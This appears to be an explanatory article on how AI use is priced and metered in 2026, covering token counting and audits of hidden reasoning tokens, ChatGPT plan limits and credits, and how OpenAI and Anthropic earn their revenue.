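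The number of attempts a model needs could alone account for much of the drop in cost. If an older model charges $1 per attempt and solves a problem once in 100 tries, a correct answer costs $100 on average. If a newer model charges 10 cents and succeeds every time, the cost of an answer falls a thousandfold, although the cost of an attempt falls only tenfold. Altman's figure is therefore believable for a problem that o1 could barely solve, but the saving would probably be much smaller for one that o1 already solved reliably. The figure also can't be used to predict anyone's total bill, because customers may spend what they save on harder problems or on agents that run all day.

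### Who reads the meter

An AI provider runs the model, counts the tokens with software on its own computers, and sends the bill. An electricity meter, by contrast, is on the customer's wall, and someone other than the supplier can test it.

Customers can check part of the count if the tokenizer is public. In *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026), the token count an API reported for Ukrainian news text was within 1.8% of an independent count using the tokenizer of Meta's open model Llama 4 Maverick. Hidden reasoning is harder to check because the customer has no text to count. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) describes a single request with 2,624 reasoning tokens, most of them hidden from the customer.

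Customers sometimes have to infer even the billing rule. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reconstructed 106,662 charges from its own experiments to find out whether the provider's output count already included reasoning tokens. The charges matched only when the reasoning tokens were added to that count. This confirmed how the provider calculated the charges, but it couldn't confirm that the model had produced that many tokens.

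*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a provider would gain from overcounting tokens. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. A model might write "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but a dishonest provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". At a fixed price per token, the customer would see the same word but pay twice as much, and the provider would keep the difference because its cost of producing the word stays the same.

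Requiring providers to disclose how likely the model was to choose each token could help customers challenge an implausible split of the text into tokens. The researchers proved that finding the most profitable split that still looks plausible is computationally hard in general, but they also showed that a provider can overcharge without finding it. They simulated a dishonest provider on 600 prompts from a public chatbot site, using open models at settings that make the output more random than usual. The overcharge depended on how many unlikely tokens the model was allowed to choose from. For one small Llama model, it reached 11.2% when the permitted choices covered 99% of the probability, 1.8% when they covered 95%, and 0.28% when they covered 90%.

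One proposed remedy is to charge for characters instead of tokens. The customer can count the characters in an answer, and splitting a word differently doesn't change the count. A provider could keep its average profit margin by multiplying its token price by the average number of tokens per character, but its margin would vary from one text to another because its costs would still depend on tokens. The remedy works for text the customer can see but would do little about hidden reasoning, and a provider would still earn more from a long answer than from a short one.

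Researchers have proposed ways to audit hidden reasoning. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) argues that an audit should check that the number of tokens is reasonable and that they contributed to the answer, without making the provider reveal its model's full reasoning. *CoIn* (2025) proposes that a trusted outside auditor check coded fingerprints of the tokens, and this method detected inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time. The method in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* uses the question and answer to estimate how long the reasoning should have been, then compares the estimate with the bill.

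In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three auditing methods, including both of these. They found that a dishonest provider could defeat any of them, because each relies on evidence the provider controls. They call for independent verification, for example through specialized hardware that certifies what it has computed, cryptographic proof, or a third party that reruns the request. All of these would need the provider's cooperation, and running every request twice would be expensive.

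A provider can count tokens accurately and still bill for unnecessary work. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) studies systems that generate several answers to a question and combine them, and measures how much a provider could add to the bill by generating more answers than it needs. The provider does generate the extra tokens, so an audit of the count alone would find nothing wrong.

These experiments simulate overcharging and are not evidence that OpenAI or any other large provider inflates its counts. A company that did so would risk losing its customers if an employee talked. Counting errors can also favor the customer, as when OpenAI undercounted some use in November 2026. But customers who pay by the token have to trust the seller's count, which people buying electricity usually don't have to do. Published costs per task give some protection against wasteful models and inflated counts,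 since extra tokens, real or not, would make a model look expensive compared with its rivals.

### Tokens as an economic statistic

Tokens are a flawed unit of work, but token counts give economists a record of AI use to study. Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026), an NPR article from July, describes a working paper by Nicola Borri, Aleh Tsyvinski and Yukun Liu that draws on 380 trillion tokens. The data come from OpenRouter, which lets developers use hundreds of models from different companies. They cover January 2024 to April 2026 and represent about 2% of AI use worldwide.

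The economists combined weekly growth in tokens, spending and active users into one measure of AI consumption, then looked at which companies' share prices tended to rise with it. The shares most sensitive to AI use, which included airlines, banks and retailers as well as technology companies, later outperformed the least sensitive by about 0.64 percentage points a week. The best argument for tokens as a common unit is that they make a weekly measure of AI use possible, which surveys and company announcements could hardly have done. Token counts are available quickly, and nearly every provider already keeps them.

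OpenRouter's customers are not typical, however. As Michigan Public points out, they are likely to be sophisticated, heavy users who shop around for low prices, and ordinary ChatGPT subscribers don't appear in the data. The finding about share prices also reflects what investors expect from AI, and those expectations may be wrong.

Token totals can also grow without any growth in useful work. Anthropic's newer tokenizer, for example, splits the same documents into 30% more tokens. Switching from chatbots to agents has a far larger effect. Smith (2026) reports in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?* that agents use about 1,000 times as many tokens as a programmer's chat with a model, mostly as input. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, cached input made up 90% of an agent's tokens at low effort but only 27% of its cost. Including spending and users in the measure, as Borri and his colleagues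 did, helps correct for this.

The same problem affects estimates that convert electricity into tokens. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes an estimate that the power available to AI in the United States in 2028 could supply everyone in the world with about 225,000 tokens a day, roughly the length of a novel. The agent that reconciled the shop's refunds in the earlier example used about 21.4 million tokens, or one person's share for 95 days. But nearly all of those tokens were cached input, which takes little electricity to process, so the job would use much less than 95 days' worth.

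## What ChatGPT's free tier and $20 subscription sell

Most ChatGPT users never get a bill like the online shop's, so OpenAI controls the cost of their tokens by limiting how much use each plan includes. During 2026 it began to count more of this use in tokens. As a result, many subscribers now have something like a meter, but it doesn't affect their monthly charge.

### The plans at the end of 2026

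ChatGPT now has three main parts. In ordinary chat, the user asks a question and a model answers it. ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI launched in July 2026, is an agent for longer jobs that end in a report or a spreadsheet. Codex is an agent for writing software.

| Plan | Monthly price | Ordinary chat | Work and Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | GPT-5.6 Luna, unlimited text | Codex with GPT-5.6 Terra |
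| Go | $8 | GPT-5.6 Luna, unlimited text | Codex with GPT-5.6 Terra |
| Plus | $20 | GPT-6 Sol, with Medium and High thinking | Both, including GPT-6 Astra |
| Pro 100 | $100 | Adds Extra High thinking and GPT-6 Pro | Larger allowance than Plus |
| Pro 200 | $200 | As Pro 100, with more GPT-6 Pro use | Larger allowance than Pro 100 |
| Pro 500 | $500 | As Pro 100, with its own GPT-6 Pro limit | Largest allowance, plus Ultrafast mode |

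The prices of the three cheapest plans come from a May 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Codex Pricing*, and the Pro prices from a November edition of OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists the models available at the end of October, shortly before the company released GPT-6.2 versions of Astra and Sol.

OpenAI removed the limit on free text messages in August 2026, apart from safeguards against abuse. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send*, free users can also press a Think button, which makes the model reason for longer, as often as they like in text chats. Uploaded files, image generation and voice still have their own limits.

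OpenAI can afford to offer unlimited text because GPT-5.6 Luna is a small model. At the rates OpenAI charges large companies, an answer with 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output costs about 0.14 cents on Luna. Someone who asked 20 such questions a day would use 84 cents' worth a month, and OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower. But OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* reported a billion weekly users, so these small costs add up, and advertising now helps pay for them.

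The August change also removed part of Go's advantage over the free tier. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go* promoted unlimited messages on the then-current model and ten times as many file uploads and images as on the free tier. Now that free users also have unlimited text, the $8 mainly buys higher limits on everything else.

A $20 Plus subscription includes a stronger model, Work and a larger Codex allowance. It also includes up to three hours of voice conversation a day, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026). Go offers the same three hours with a smaller voice model. Thinking has a limit on Plus but none on Free, probably because Plus uses a more expensive model. At OpenAI's rates for large companies, GPT-6 Sol's output costs about eight times as much as Luna's.

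Reaching a limit doesn't by itself raise a subscriber's bill. In ordinary chat, ChatGPT may continue with another model. On Pro 200, for instance, it switches from GPT-6 Pro to GPT-5.6 at Medium thinking when the weekly limit runs out. Codex can finish its current step, according to OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*. Subscribers then have to wait, upgrade, use a saved reset or buy credits, and those on the $20 plan who wait still pay $20.

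### How OpenAI arrived at $20

OpenAI seems to have set the price of Plus with little regard to what a subscriber would cost. It launched ChatGPT in November 2022 with no plan for making money from it, and Altman told a meeting that December that he would consider any idea for paying for it. *Sam Altman says he’s losing money on OpenAI’s $200-per-month subscriptions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes Altman on how the company then chose the price. He believed it had tested two prices, $20 and $42. He said people thought $42 was a little too much and were happy with $20, so OpenAI picked $20. He added that the process was not rigorous, as it would be if a company hired someone to do a pricing study.

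Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, remembers a slightly more methodical process. In an interview quoted by Willison (2025), he said he had "this kind of panic attack" about launching subscriptions, because OpenAI was taking the product down all the time. He posted a Google Form on the chat service Discord with the four questions "you're supposed to ask" about pricing. He probably meant a standard survey that asks at what prices a product would seem too cheap, a bargain, expensive and too expensive. Turley recalled a debate over a price slightly above $20, while Altman remembered a price more than twice as high. Both described asking customers what they would pay, and neither mentioned calculating the cost of an average user.

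Turley said that many other companies had copied the price, and wondered whether OpenAI had "erase[d] a bunch of market cap" by setting it so low. If he is right about the copying, $20 became the usual price of an AI subscription because of a quick decision OpenAI made during a capacity shortage, so it is poor evidence of what the service costs to provide.

Altman also chose the price of the $200 Pro plan himself and expected to make money on it. In January 2025, about a month after its launch, he wrote on X that OpenAI was losing money on Pro because "people use it much more than we expected". He gave no figures and didn't say which costs he was counting. But he blamed heavy use, so inference costs were evidently a large part of the problem.

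In an interview published around the same time, Altman said that many customers were asking for usage-based pricing. The Decoder reports that he gave the example of a customer who might need $1,000 of compute one month and very little in another. He ruled out charging by time, which reminded him of AOL, the early internet provider that billed by the hour. His example fits a business with irregular projects better than someone who asks a few questions a day. The customers who wanted usage-based pricing may therefore have been different people from those who complained two months later about his idea of turning the $20 plan into credits.

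Those critics' proposals included a way to top up the existing plans and a new plan at $50 to $70. OpenAI has since done something close to both. It sells extra credits to subscribers who run out, and its cheapest Pro plan costs $100.

### How light users pay for heavy ones

A flat fee works if light users cost less than they pay and there are enough of them to offset the heavy users. Suppose 100 people pay $20 a month, and 90 of them cost the provider $5 each while the other 10 cost $100 each. The total cost is $1,450, or $14.50 per subscriber, so the provider has $550 left over.

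If half of the light users cancel, the average cost per user rises to about $22.27, even though nobody is using the service more. This is more than the fee, so the provider loses $125 a month. The provider makes $15 on each light user and loses $80 on each heavy user, so it needs at least 54 light users to cover its losses on the ten heavy users.

| Subscribers | Total cost | Average cost | Result at $20 |
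|---|---|---|---|
| 90 light, 10 heavy | $1,450 | $14.50 | $550 surplus |
| 45 light, 10 heavy | $1,225 | $22.27 | $125 loss |
| 45 light, 10 heavy, with use limited to $60 each | $825 | $15.00 | $275 surplus |

Raising the fee to $25 would cover the cost again, but only while at least 38 of the 45 remaining light users stayed. Light users have the most reason to leave, and each one who does raises the average cost of serving those who remain. Economists call this adverse selection, and insurers face it when healthy customers drop out. A limit, shown in the last row of the table, is attractive to the provider because it reduces the cost of serving the heaviest users without changing the light users' plan. The provider can then sell the heaviest users more, by the unit or through a more expensive plan.

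Pro probably had few light users from the start. Hardly anyone pays $200 a month to ask simple questions, so light users' fees covered little of the cost of serving people who used it all day. OpenAI may also have made it harder for light users to subsidize heavy users on Plus by giving free users unlimited text. A Plus subscriber who asks only simple questions can now save $20 a month by going back to the free plan, although its model is weaker. The subscribers who stay are then more likely to use thinking models and agents.

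### Paying a flat fee when a meter would be cheaper

Many light subscribers would pay less by the token. Under OpenAI's token-based agreements with large companies, GPT-6 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A 1,000-token question with a 1,000-token answer would cost 1.2 cents, so $20 would buy about 1,670 of these exchanges, or 55 a day for a month. If each answer also took 3,000 reasoning tokens, $20 would buy about 16 a day. These estimates exclude long conversations, files and images, but someone who asks a few questions a day is probably well below either number.

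Economists had already noticed this preference in telephone customers. *The Demand for Local Telephone Service* (Kenneth Train, Daniel McFadden and Moshe Ben-Akiva, 1987) modeled how households chose between calling plans and found that they favored flat-rate service over measured service by more than the difference in their bills could explain. Researchers call this the flat-rate bias.

Anja Lambrecht and Bernd Skiera (2006), in *Paying Too Much and Being Happy About It*, studied why some customers of an internet provider overpaid on a flat rate. Some wanted insurance against an unusually high bill. Some enjoyed the service less when they could feel the cost mounting, which the researchers call the taximeter effect. Others overestimated how much they would use. Customers who overpaid on a flat rate were not significantly more likely to leave, whereas those who overpaid on a pay-per-use plan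 were. A provider can therefore profit from a flat fee even when its customers could save money elsewhere.

The ChatGPT subscribers who told Altman about "credit anxiety" in 2025 described the taximeter effect almost exactly. The case for insurance may be stronger for AI than it was for telephones, because the cost of a request is harder to predict. A caller knows that an hour costs more than a minute, but a subscriber can't easily tell whether an agent will use 50,000 tokens or two million. That uncertainty also makes unlimited use riskier for the seller. A person can talk on the phone for only so many hours a day, while someone with several agents can use tokens around the clock.

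### The limits of 2026

OpenAI already limited Codex by the number of messages. In May 2026 a Plus subscriber could send 15 to 80 messages to GPT-5.5 in five hours. The range was wide because a message might ask for a one-line correction or for changes throughout a large program. The $100 plan normally included five times as much Codex use as Plus, and the $200 plan included 20 times as much for ten times the price of Plus.

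Subscribers can spend prepaid credits once they use up their plan's allowance. On 2 April, OpenAI began deducting these credits by the number of tokens used instead of an average amount per message. The change did not affect subscribers who stayed within their allowance.

Plus subscribers noticed in late August, when OpenAI brought back a five-hour limit on Work and Codex, from which Pro subscribers were exempt. According to Android Authority's *Bad news* (2026), OpenAI wanted to manage its compute while still offering generous weekly use. A weekly limit caps a subscriber's total use but lets them use it all in one afternoon. A five-hour limit spreads that use out, which reduces the number of chips OpenAI needs at its busiest times.

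On 29 September OpenAI launched the $500 plan and announced that from 30 October the $200 plan would include half as much Work and Codex use at the same price (Constantin, 2026, *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*). If the $200 plan still included 20 times as much use as Plus before the cut, it would then have included ten times as much for ten times the price, with no bulk discount.

OpenAI backed down on 29 October, the day before the cut was due. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads product work on Codex, announced that OpenAI had heard customers' "kind feedback" and was doubling the limits on every Pro plan and on the more expensive Business seats (quoted in McNeal, 2026, *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*).

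Most existing Pro 200 subscribers, however, did not have their limits doubled. OpenAI says the increase on that plan applied only to people with the new, lower allowance, and raised them to what the others already had. The subscribers who had complained about a cut kept their old limits. Limits doubled on Pro 100 and Pro 500 and stayed the same on Plus, the $20 plan.

The episode shows that a provider can change the price per unit of use without changing the subscription fee. Halving the usage that $200 buys would have doubled the price per unit for anyone who used the whole allowance. The episode also shows that customers notice such changes, and that OpenAI thought their goodwill was worth the extra compute, at least in a month when it was trying to sell them a more expensive plan.

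### One allowance, counted in tokens

The next change came within days. OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits* announced that from December, Plus, Pro and Business customers would have a single allowance for ChatGPT and Codex, measured in tokens. Usage would depend on the model and the task. Instant chat, the setting for quick everyday answers, would not count toward the allowance. Subscribers who ran out could wait for it to reset, upgrade, or buy credits for eligible features.

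Work and Codex already shared a usage limit. *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* (Keverenge, 2026) explains that ordinary chat with a thinking model will also count toward it. Before the change, someone who had used up the Codex allowance could keep working through a difficult question in ordinary chat. After the change, an afternoon of programming leaves less of the shared allowance for research in the evening.

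Whether a subscriber loses from this depends on the size of the new allowance. Suppose the old plan offered 100 units of agent use and 50 of thinking in chat, and the new one offers 120 units to split between them. A programmer who hardly ever chats would get 20% more agent use, while someone who used to exhaust both limits would have 30 fewer units. If the new allowance were 150 units, nobody would lose and many people would gain some flexibility.

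OpenAI has not published the size of the new allowance. It said only that it expected most users would not have to wait for a reset more often than before. Keverenge reports this as an expectation that most users will hit their limits less often, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI made. *OpenAI Merges ChatGPT Chat and Work Into One Usage Meter* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a spokesperson acknowledged to TechCrunch that a small fraction of the heaviest users might run out sooner. That suggests the new allowance is smaller than the two old ones combined, at least for some people. People who send very long messages could also run out sooner because usage is now measured in tokens instead of messages.

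Subscribers were suspicious well before the change arrived. TechRadar's *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'*, an opinion column of 3 November, predicted that many paying customers would dislike it. OpenAI's best argument for the change is that messages were always a poor measure of use. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* estimates that a standard Business seat allows 5 to 45 messages in five hours on GPT-6 Astra and 250 to 2,000 on GPT-5.6 Luna. Under a message limit, someone who asks short questions uses up the allowance as fast as someone who uploads whole books. Counting tokens removes that unfairness, but subscribers can no longer work out how many questions they have left.

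The change had only partly taken effect at the start of December. OpenAI gave the combined version of Chat and Work to a small group of Pro users on 24 November. *OpenAI Sets Global Reset for ChatGPT Work and Codex Usage Limits* (Faisal, 2026), dated 1 December, reports that the rollout was still reaching more Pro users and that no plan had a published allowance in tokens. Plus users were complaining about new limits at about the same time, according to the headline of TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* At that pace the whole allowance would last 28 minutes, and a subscriber who watches it that closely has the taximeter effect even without being charged by use. It is unclear from the complaint whether these users were already on the shared allowance.

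Some use remains outside the shared allowance. OpenAI's "dots", personal agents that run in the background, had a separate, extended limit when Sottiaux wrote about them in October. They closely resemble what Altman described at the BlackRock summit, tokens running all the time to help people. For now, the kind of use that best fits his argument for metering doesn't count toward subscribers' main limit.

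On Business plans, ChatGPT can automatically add reasoning when the user has selected Instant, and OpenAI warns that this may count against the reasoning allowance. A worker who never chooses a thinking model could therefore use part of the allowance. Users can adjust this behavior in their settings.

### Credits and the price of speed

Once a subscriber has used up the allowance, credits make the subscription work much more like the API. OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)* lists how many credits the company deducts per million tokens when a subscriber uses ChatGPT inside Word, Excel or PowerPoint. GPT-6 Astra costs 250 credits for input and 1,250 for output, and GPT-5.6 Sol costs 100 and 500. OpenAI says these are its API rates. Astra's API price was $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so a credit corresponds to four cents.

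At that rate, a typical Excel request, which OpenAI estimates at 5 to 20 credits, would cost 20 to 80 cents. A PowerPoint request, at 10 to 50 credits, would cost 40 cents to $2. Twenty dollars' worth of credits would cover 25 to 100 Excel requests.

Economists call a plan with a fee, an allowance and a charge for further use a three-part tariff, and mobile phone companies have sold such plans for decades. The bill is:

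monthly cost = fee + (credits used beyond the allowance × price per credit)

A subscriber pays nothing extra for a request within the allowance, although it leaves less for later in the week. Each request beyond the allowance has a price. Unlike most phone customers, a ChatGPT subscriber who runs out can wait instead of paying, which keeps the second part of the formula at zero.

Credits apply to the agents and the office features, and buying them doesn't give more use of every model in ordinary chat. They expire after 12 months, and OpenAI normally gives no refunds. Subscribers can turn on automatic top-ups. If they set a minimum of 100 credits and a target of 500, a balance of 40 would trigger a purchase of 460. A balance can fall below zero when several tasks run at the same time, and the next purchase first covers the shortfall. A limited group of Free and Go users can also buy credits.

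On plans that charge credits for extra chat, OpenAI still sets some prices per message. Its *Codex rate card* lists a GPT-6 Pro message at about 50 credits (about $2 at four cents a credit) and a GPT-5.6 Sol message at about 10 (about 40 cents), with no charge for Instant.

The included allowance doesn't follow API prices exactly. Fast mode uses the allowance at 2.5 times the standard rate, while companies that pay by the token pay twice the standard price for it. Ultrafast uses the allowance at eight times the standard rate but takes only six times as many credits. OpenAI thus applies a higher multiplier for speed to the allowance than to usage people pay for separately. It may want to discourage subscribers from using scarce fast capacity when that use brings in no extra revenue.

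### The GPT-6.2 undercount

In late November many subscribers found that their allowance was running out faster because OpenAI had corrected a mistake made at the launch of GPT-6.2, which undercounted use of the new Astra and Sol models. Barlow (2026), in *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over*, quotes the company's notice to customers that "the same work will use more of your plan's usage allowance". OpenAI estimated that people would reach their limits up to 40% faster on Astra and about 25% faster on Sol.

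"Faster" can be read in two ways. If the same work now uses 40% more of the allowance, an allowance that used to last five hours on Astra lasts about three hours and 34 minutes. If users reach the limit in 40% less time, it lasts three hours. On Sol, it lasts four hours under the first reading and three hours and 45 minutes under the second. The first reading better fits the wording about the same work using more.

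Barlow's headline calls this a billing mistake, though the monthly fee stayed the same. OpenAI had been giving subscribers more than it intended, and stopped. A customer who joined in the meantime would still have seen the correction as a price increase, since $20 now bought less work than it had the week before. Without a published allowance, subscribers could not tell that the earlier count was too low and had to trust OpenAI that the later one was right.

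The correction came just as the first Pro users were moving to the shared allowance, so users who reached their limit early in the following days could have blamed the corrected count, the merger or a longer task. OpenAI scheduled a reset of Work and Codex limits for all paid plans on 2 December, which would refill allowances once but not change the new rate of use.

### What is metered and what is still flat

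A provider can measure use without charging for it, and most of ChatGPT's recent changes concern how use is measured. The table shows measurement and charging separately, and assumes the December change has reached the customer.

| Plan | No limit in normal use | Counts against a limit | Charged by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | Text chat | Codex, files, images and voice | Credits, for a limited group |
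| Plus | Instant chat | Thinking, Work and Codex in tokens, and voice in hours | Credits beyond the allowance |
| Pro | Instant chat, and voice on Pro 200 | Thinking, Work and Codex in tokens | Credits beyond the allowance |
| Business | Instant chat | Thinking, Work and Codex in tokens | Credits the company buys |
| Enterprise, on a token agreement | None | Budgets the company sets | All model use, including Instant chat |

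Only the Enterprise agreement in the last row fully matches Altman's picture of people buying intelligence on a meter. Under that agreement, OpenAI now charges per token instead of per message, and it bills Instant chat at the same rates as any other use of the model.

The price of a request therefore depends on the customer's plan and remaining allowance. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT in Word to summarize a 100,000-token contract, and GPT-5.6 Sol uses 2,000 tokens to reason and reply. At the rates OpenAI listed in the autumn, a company on a token agreement pays 44 cents. A Plus subscriber with enough allowance left pays nothing extra. One who has run out can spend 11 credits, which also cost 44 cents, or wait until the allowance resets and get the summary at no extra charge.

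## How OpenAI and other model providers earn their revenue

Altman's forecast covered both Anthropic and Meta, since he spoke of "every other model provider". Anthropic gets nearly four fifths of its revenue from customers who are charged by usage, while Meta gets almost all of its revenue from advertising rather than from selling tokens. Accounts for 2025 and 2026 can't disprove a forecast, but they show who pays each company, what for, and whether the charge rises with use.

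### OpenAI's consumer and business revenue

OpenAI has disclosed less than Anthropic. It filed confidentially for a public share offering on 8 June 2026, according to PitchBook (2026). The journalist Ed Zitron made its audited 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Friar's figure of more than $20 billion for the same year is higher because OpenAI annualized it, scaling up a recent period's sales to a full year at a time when sales were growing fast. By September 2026 OpenAI was on track to pass $40 billion in annualized revenue, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026).

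These totals don't show how customers paid. In June 2026, Friar said on the All-In podcast that revenue was "pretty balanced about 50 50" between consumers and businesses, according to Podcast Digest's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar*. A year earlier, an audience member at the Sequoia event had said to Altman that most of OpenAI's revenue came from consumer subscriptions. The balance seems to have shifted toward businesses, as one would expect if Altman is right.

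However, some consumers buy credits, and many businesses pay a fixed price per seat for ChatGPT, so not all consumer revenue comes from flat fees and not all business revenue is metered. Suppose OpenAI earned $40 billion a year, half from consumers and half from businesses. If three quarters of the business revenue were metered and consumers bought $1 billion in credits, metered sales would total $16 billion, or 40%. With the same credit sales, they would pass half only if businesses paid for almost everything by use. Metered sales were therefore probably a minority of OpenAI's revenue in June 2026, though perhaps a large one.

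Friar also described how OpenAI forecasts its revenue. For 2026 and 2027, she starts from the number of users and what they pay. For later years, she starts from the compute OpenAI has bought and estimates how much revenue it should bring in. This second method applies Altman's idea that "compute is revenues", and it works only if OpenAI can predict what a unit of compute will earn.

How much a token earns depends heavily on who uses it. Friar said that if she were optimizing only for today, she would give every token to the API. She spoke loosely of an order of magnitude's difference from consumers, apparently meaning that a token earns about ten times as much on the API. If so, and if business revenue is mostly API revenue, an even split of revenue between consumers and businesses would mean that consumers use about ten times as many tokens. OpenAI could then raise its revenue without building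 more capacity, by moving some from ChatGPT's free users to the API. Instead, it has chosen to look for ways to earn enough from those users to cover the cost of serving them.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

Altman mentioned advertising about a minute before he said in Washington that OpenAI's business would look like selling tokens. According to Rev's transcript, he listed ads among the things OpenAI does that "look weird" and said they "seem like maybe not the most profitable thing we could do". He said the company does them because it believes in making intelligence abundant.

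OpenAI began testing ads on its Free and Go plans early in 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. When OpenAI announced the test, it said the ads would be labeled, would appear below the answer, and would not influence what the model wrote. Someone who asks for a dinner recipe might see an ad for grocery delivery.

Online advertisers usually pay each time an ad appears or someone clicks on it, so they pay for attention rather than tokens. OpenAI pays to produce the tokens that free users consume. A 2,000-token essay costs OpenAI far more to produce than an answer naming the capital of Peru, but the ad under the essay earns no more. A longer answer brings in more money on the API, but on the free plan it only adds to the cost. OpenAI therefore has a reason to keep free answers short and the free model small.

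Ads don't have to earn much to cover the cost of free answers. A typical free answer costs about 0.14 cents at OpenAI's rates for large companies, or $1.40 per thousand answers. If one answer in ten carried an ad, each ad would have to bring in 1.4 cents. If advertisers paid only for clicks, and one person in a hundred clicked, each click would have to bring in $1.40. Both amounts would be lower at OpenAI's own costs.

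Friar thinks the ads can do much better than break even. She told the podcast that ChatGPT has at least 11% of the search market, and that this understates its use because a conversation with 50 questions counts as a single search. People tell ChatGPT what they want to buy, and it can remember earlier conversations. She said this combines what Google knows about a person's intentions with what Meta knows about the person, which makes ChatGPT a "very potent ad platform".

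That was a sales pitch, and she supported it with market share rather than revenue. For ads to bring in a tenth of $40 billion, OpenAI would need about $4 a year from each of its billion weekly users. Even then, ads would earn much less than subscriptions or business customers. But every dollar from ads makes it slightly harder for metered sales to become most of OpenAI's revenue, so Altman was building up a business that doesn't fit his description of the industry.

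### Anthropic's metered sales

A company must file a registration statement, known as an S-1, before it sells shares to the American public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) dates from 26 October, and the company had amended it three times by 17 November. The filing gives outsiders a much better view of Anthropic than they have of OpenAI. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, its first year of commercial sales, and $386 million in 2024. Revenue rose to about $4.6 billion in 2025 and was $33.2 billion between January and September 2026.

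The table shows how customers paid in 2026. The first row uses figures from Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, and the last row uses figures from Sacra. The middle row is the difference between the two, so it is approximate.

| Period in 2026 | Metered use | Subscriptions | Metered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | $13.1 billion | $3.2 billion | 80% |
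| July to September | $13.2 billion | $3.7 billion | 78% |
| January to September | $26.3 billion | $6.9 billion | 79% |

Anthropic thus fits the revenue reading of Altman's claim well, and it earns nothing from advertising. After OpenAI began testing ads, Anthropic ran a Super Bowl campaign pledging that Claude would stay ad-free. But the metered share of Anthropic's revenue was no higher in the third quarter than in the first half of the year, so subscription revenue was growing at least as fast as metered revenue. Price cuts may be part of the reason. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price reductions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second quarter and the third.

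"Metered use" also covers slightly more than tokens, since it presumably includes charges such as the $0.08 an hour for hosted agents. One customer can pay in both ways, as with the Enterprise plan Sacra describes, which costs $20 per seat per month plus all model use at API rates. Enterprise users who don't write code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). If that average includes a $20 seat, the metered part could be nearly $55.

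Most of the revenue comes from about 0.03% of customers. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the twelve months to 30 September 2026. Together they accounted for 74% of revenue, according to Sacra, and about 40 million smaller customers accounted for the rest. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the count of large customers includes "prosumers", individuals who buy tools for professional use.

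The smaller customers paid an average of about $230 each over the year, close to the $240 cost of a $20 monthly subscription for twelve months. However, the group also includes small API users, and many customers must have joined partway through the year. Most of Anthropic's customers could well be on flat fees even though most of its revenue is metered. If so, the billing and revenue readings lead to different conclusions about Anthropic, as they did for the invented provider with one large API customer.

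### What a metered customer owes next month

Subscribers pay every month until they cancel, while metered customers pay only for what they use. Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

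The difference affects the annualized figures that AI companies like to quote. Willison (2026) reproduces a description of Anthropic's method by Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, who cites a person familiar with the matter:

annualized revenue = (metered sales in the last 28 days × 13) + (monthly subscription revenue × 12)

A company with $1 billion of metered sales in 28 days and $200 million a month from subscriptions would have annualized revenue of $15.4 billion. If its customers then halved their use, the figure would drop to $8.9 billion within four weeks, even if nobody canceled. Sacra estimates that Anthropic reached $80 billion on this kind of measure at the end of October. That is what customers would pay if they kept spending at the same rate for a year, which most of them haven't promised to do.

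Anthropic has been trying to get more business customers to commit to future spending by offering lower token rates in exchange for non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. At the end of September it had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, up from $10.8 billion in June but less than its third-quarter revenue.

These contracts make usage-based pricing work more like a subscription. A customer that has committed to $10 million a year and uses $6 million worth of tokens still pays $10 million. It pays more only if its usage exceeds the minimum, just as a ChatGPT subscriber who buys credits pays extra only after using up the allowance. OpenAI has been adding usage-based charges to its subscriptions, and Anthropic has been moving the other way by adding fixed charges, so the two companies' pricing may end up more alike than their revenue figures suggest.

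### Sales through the cloud companies

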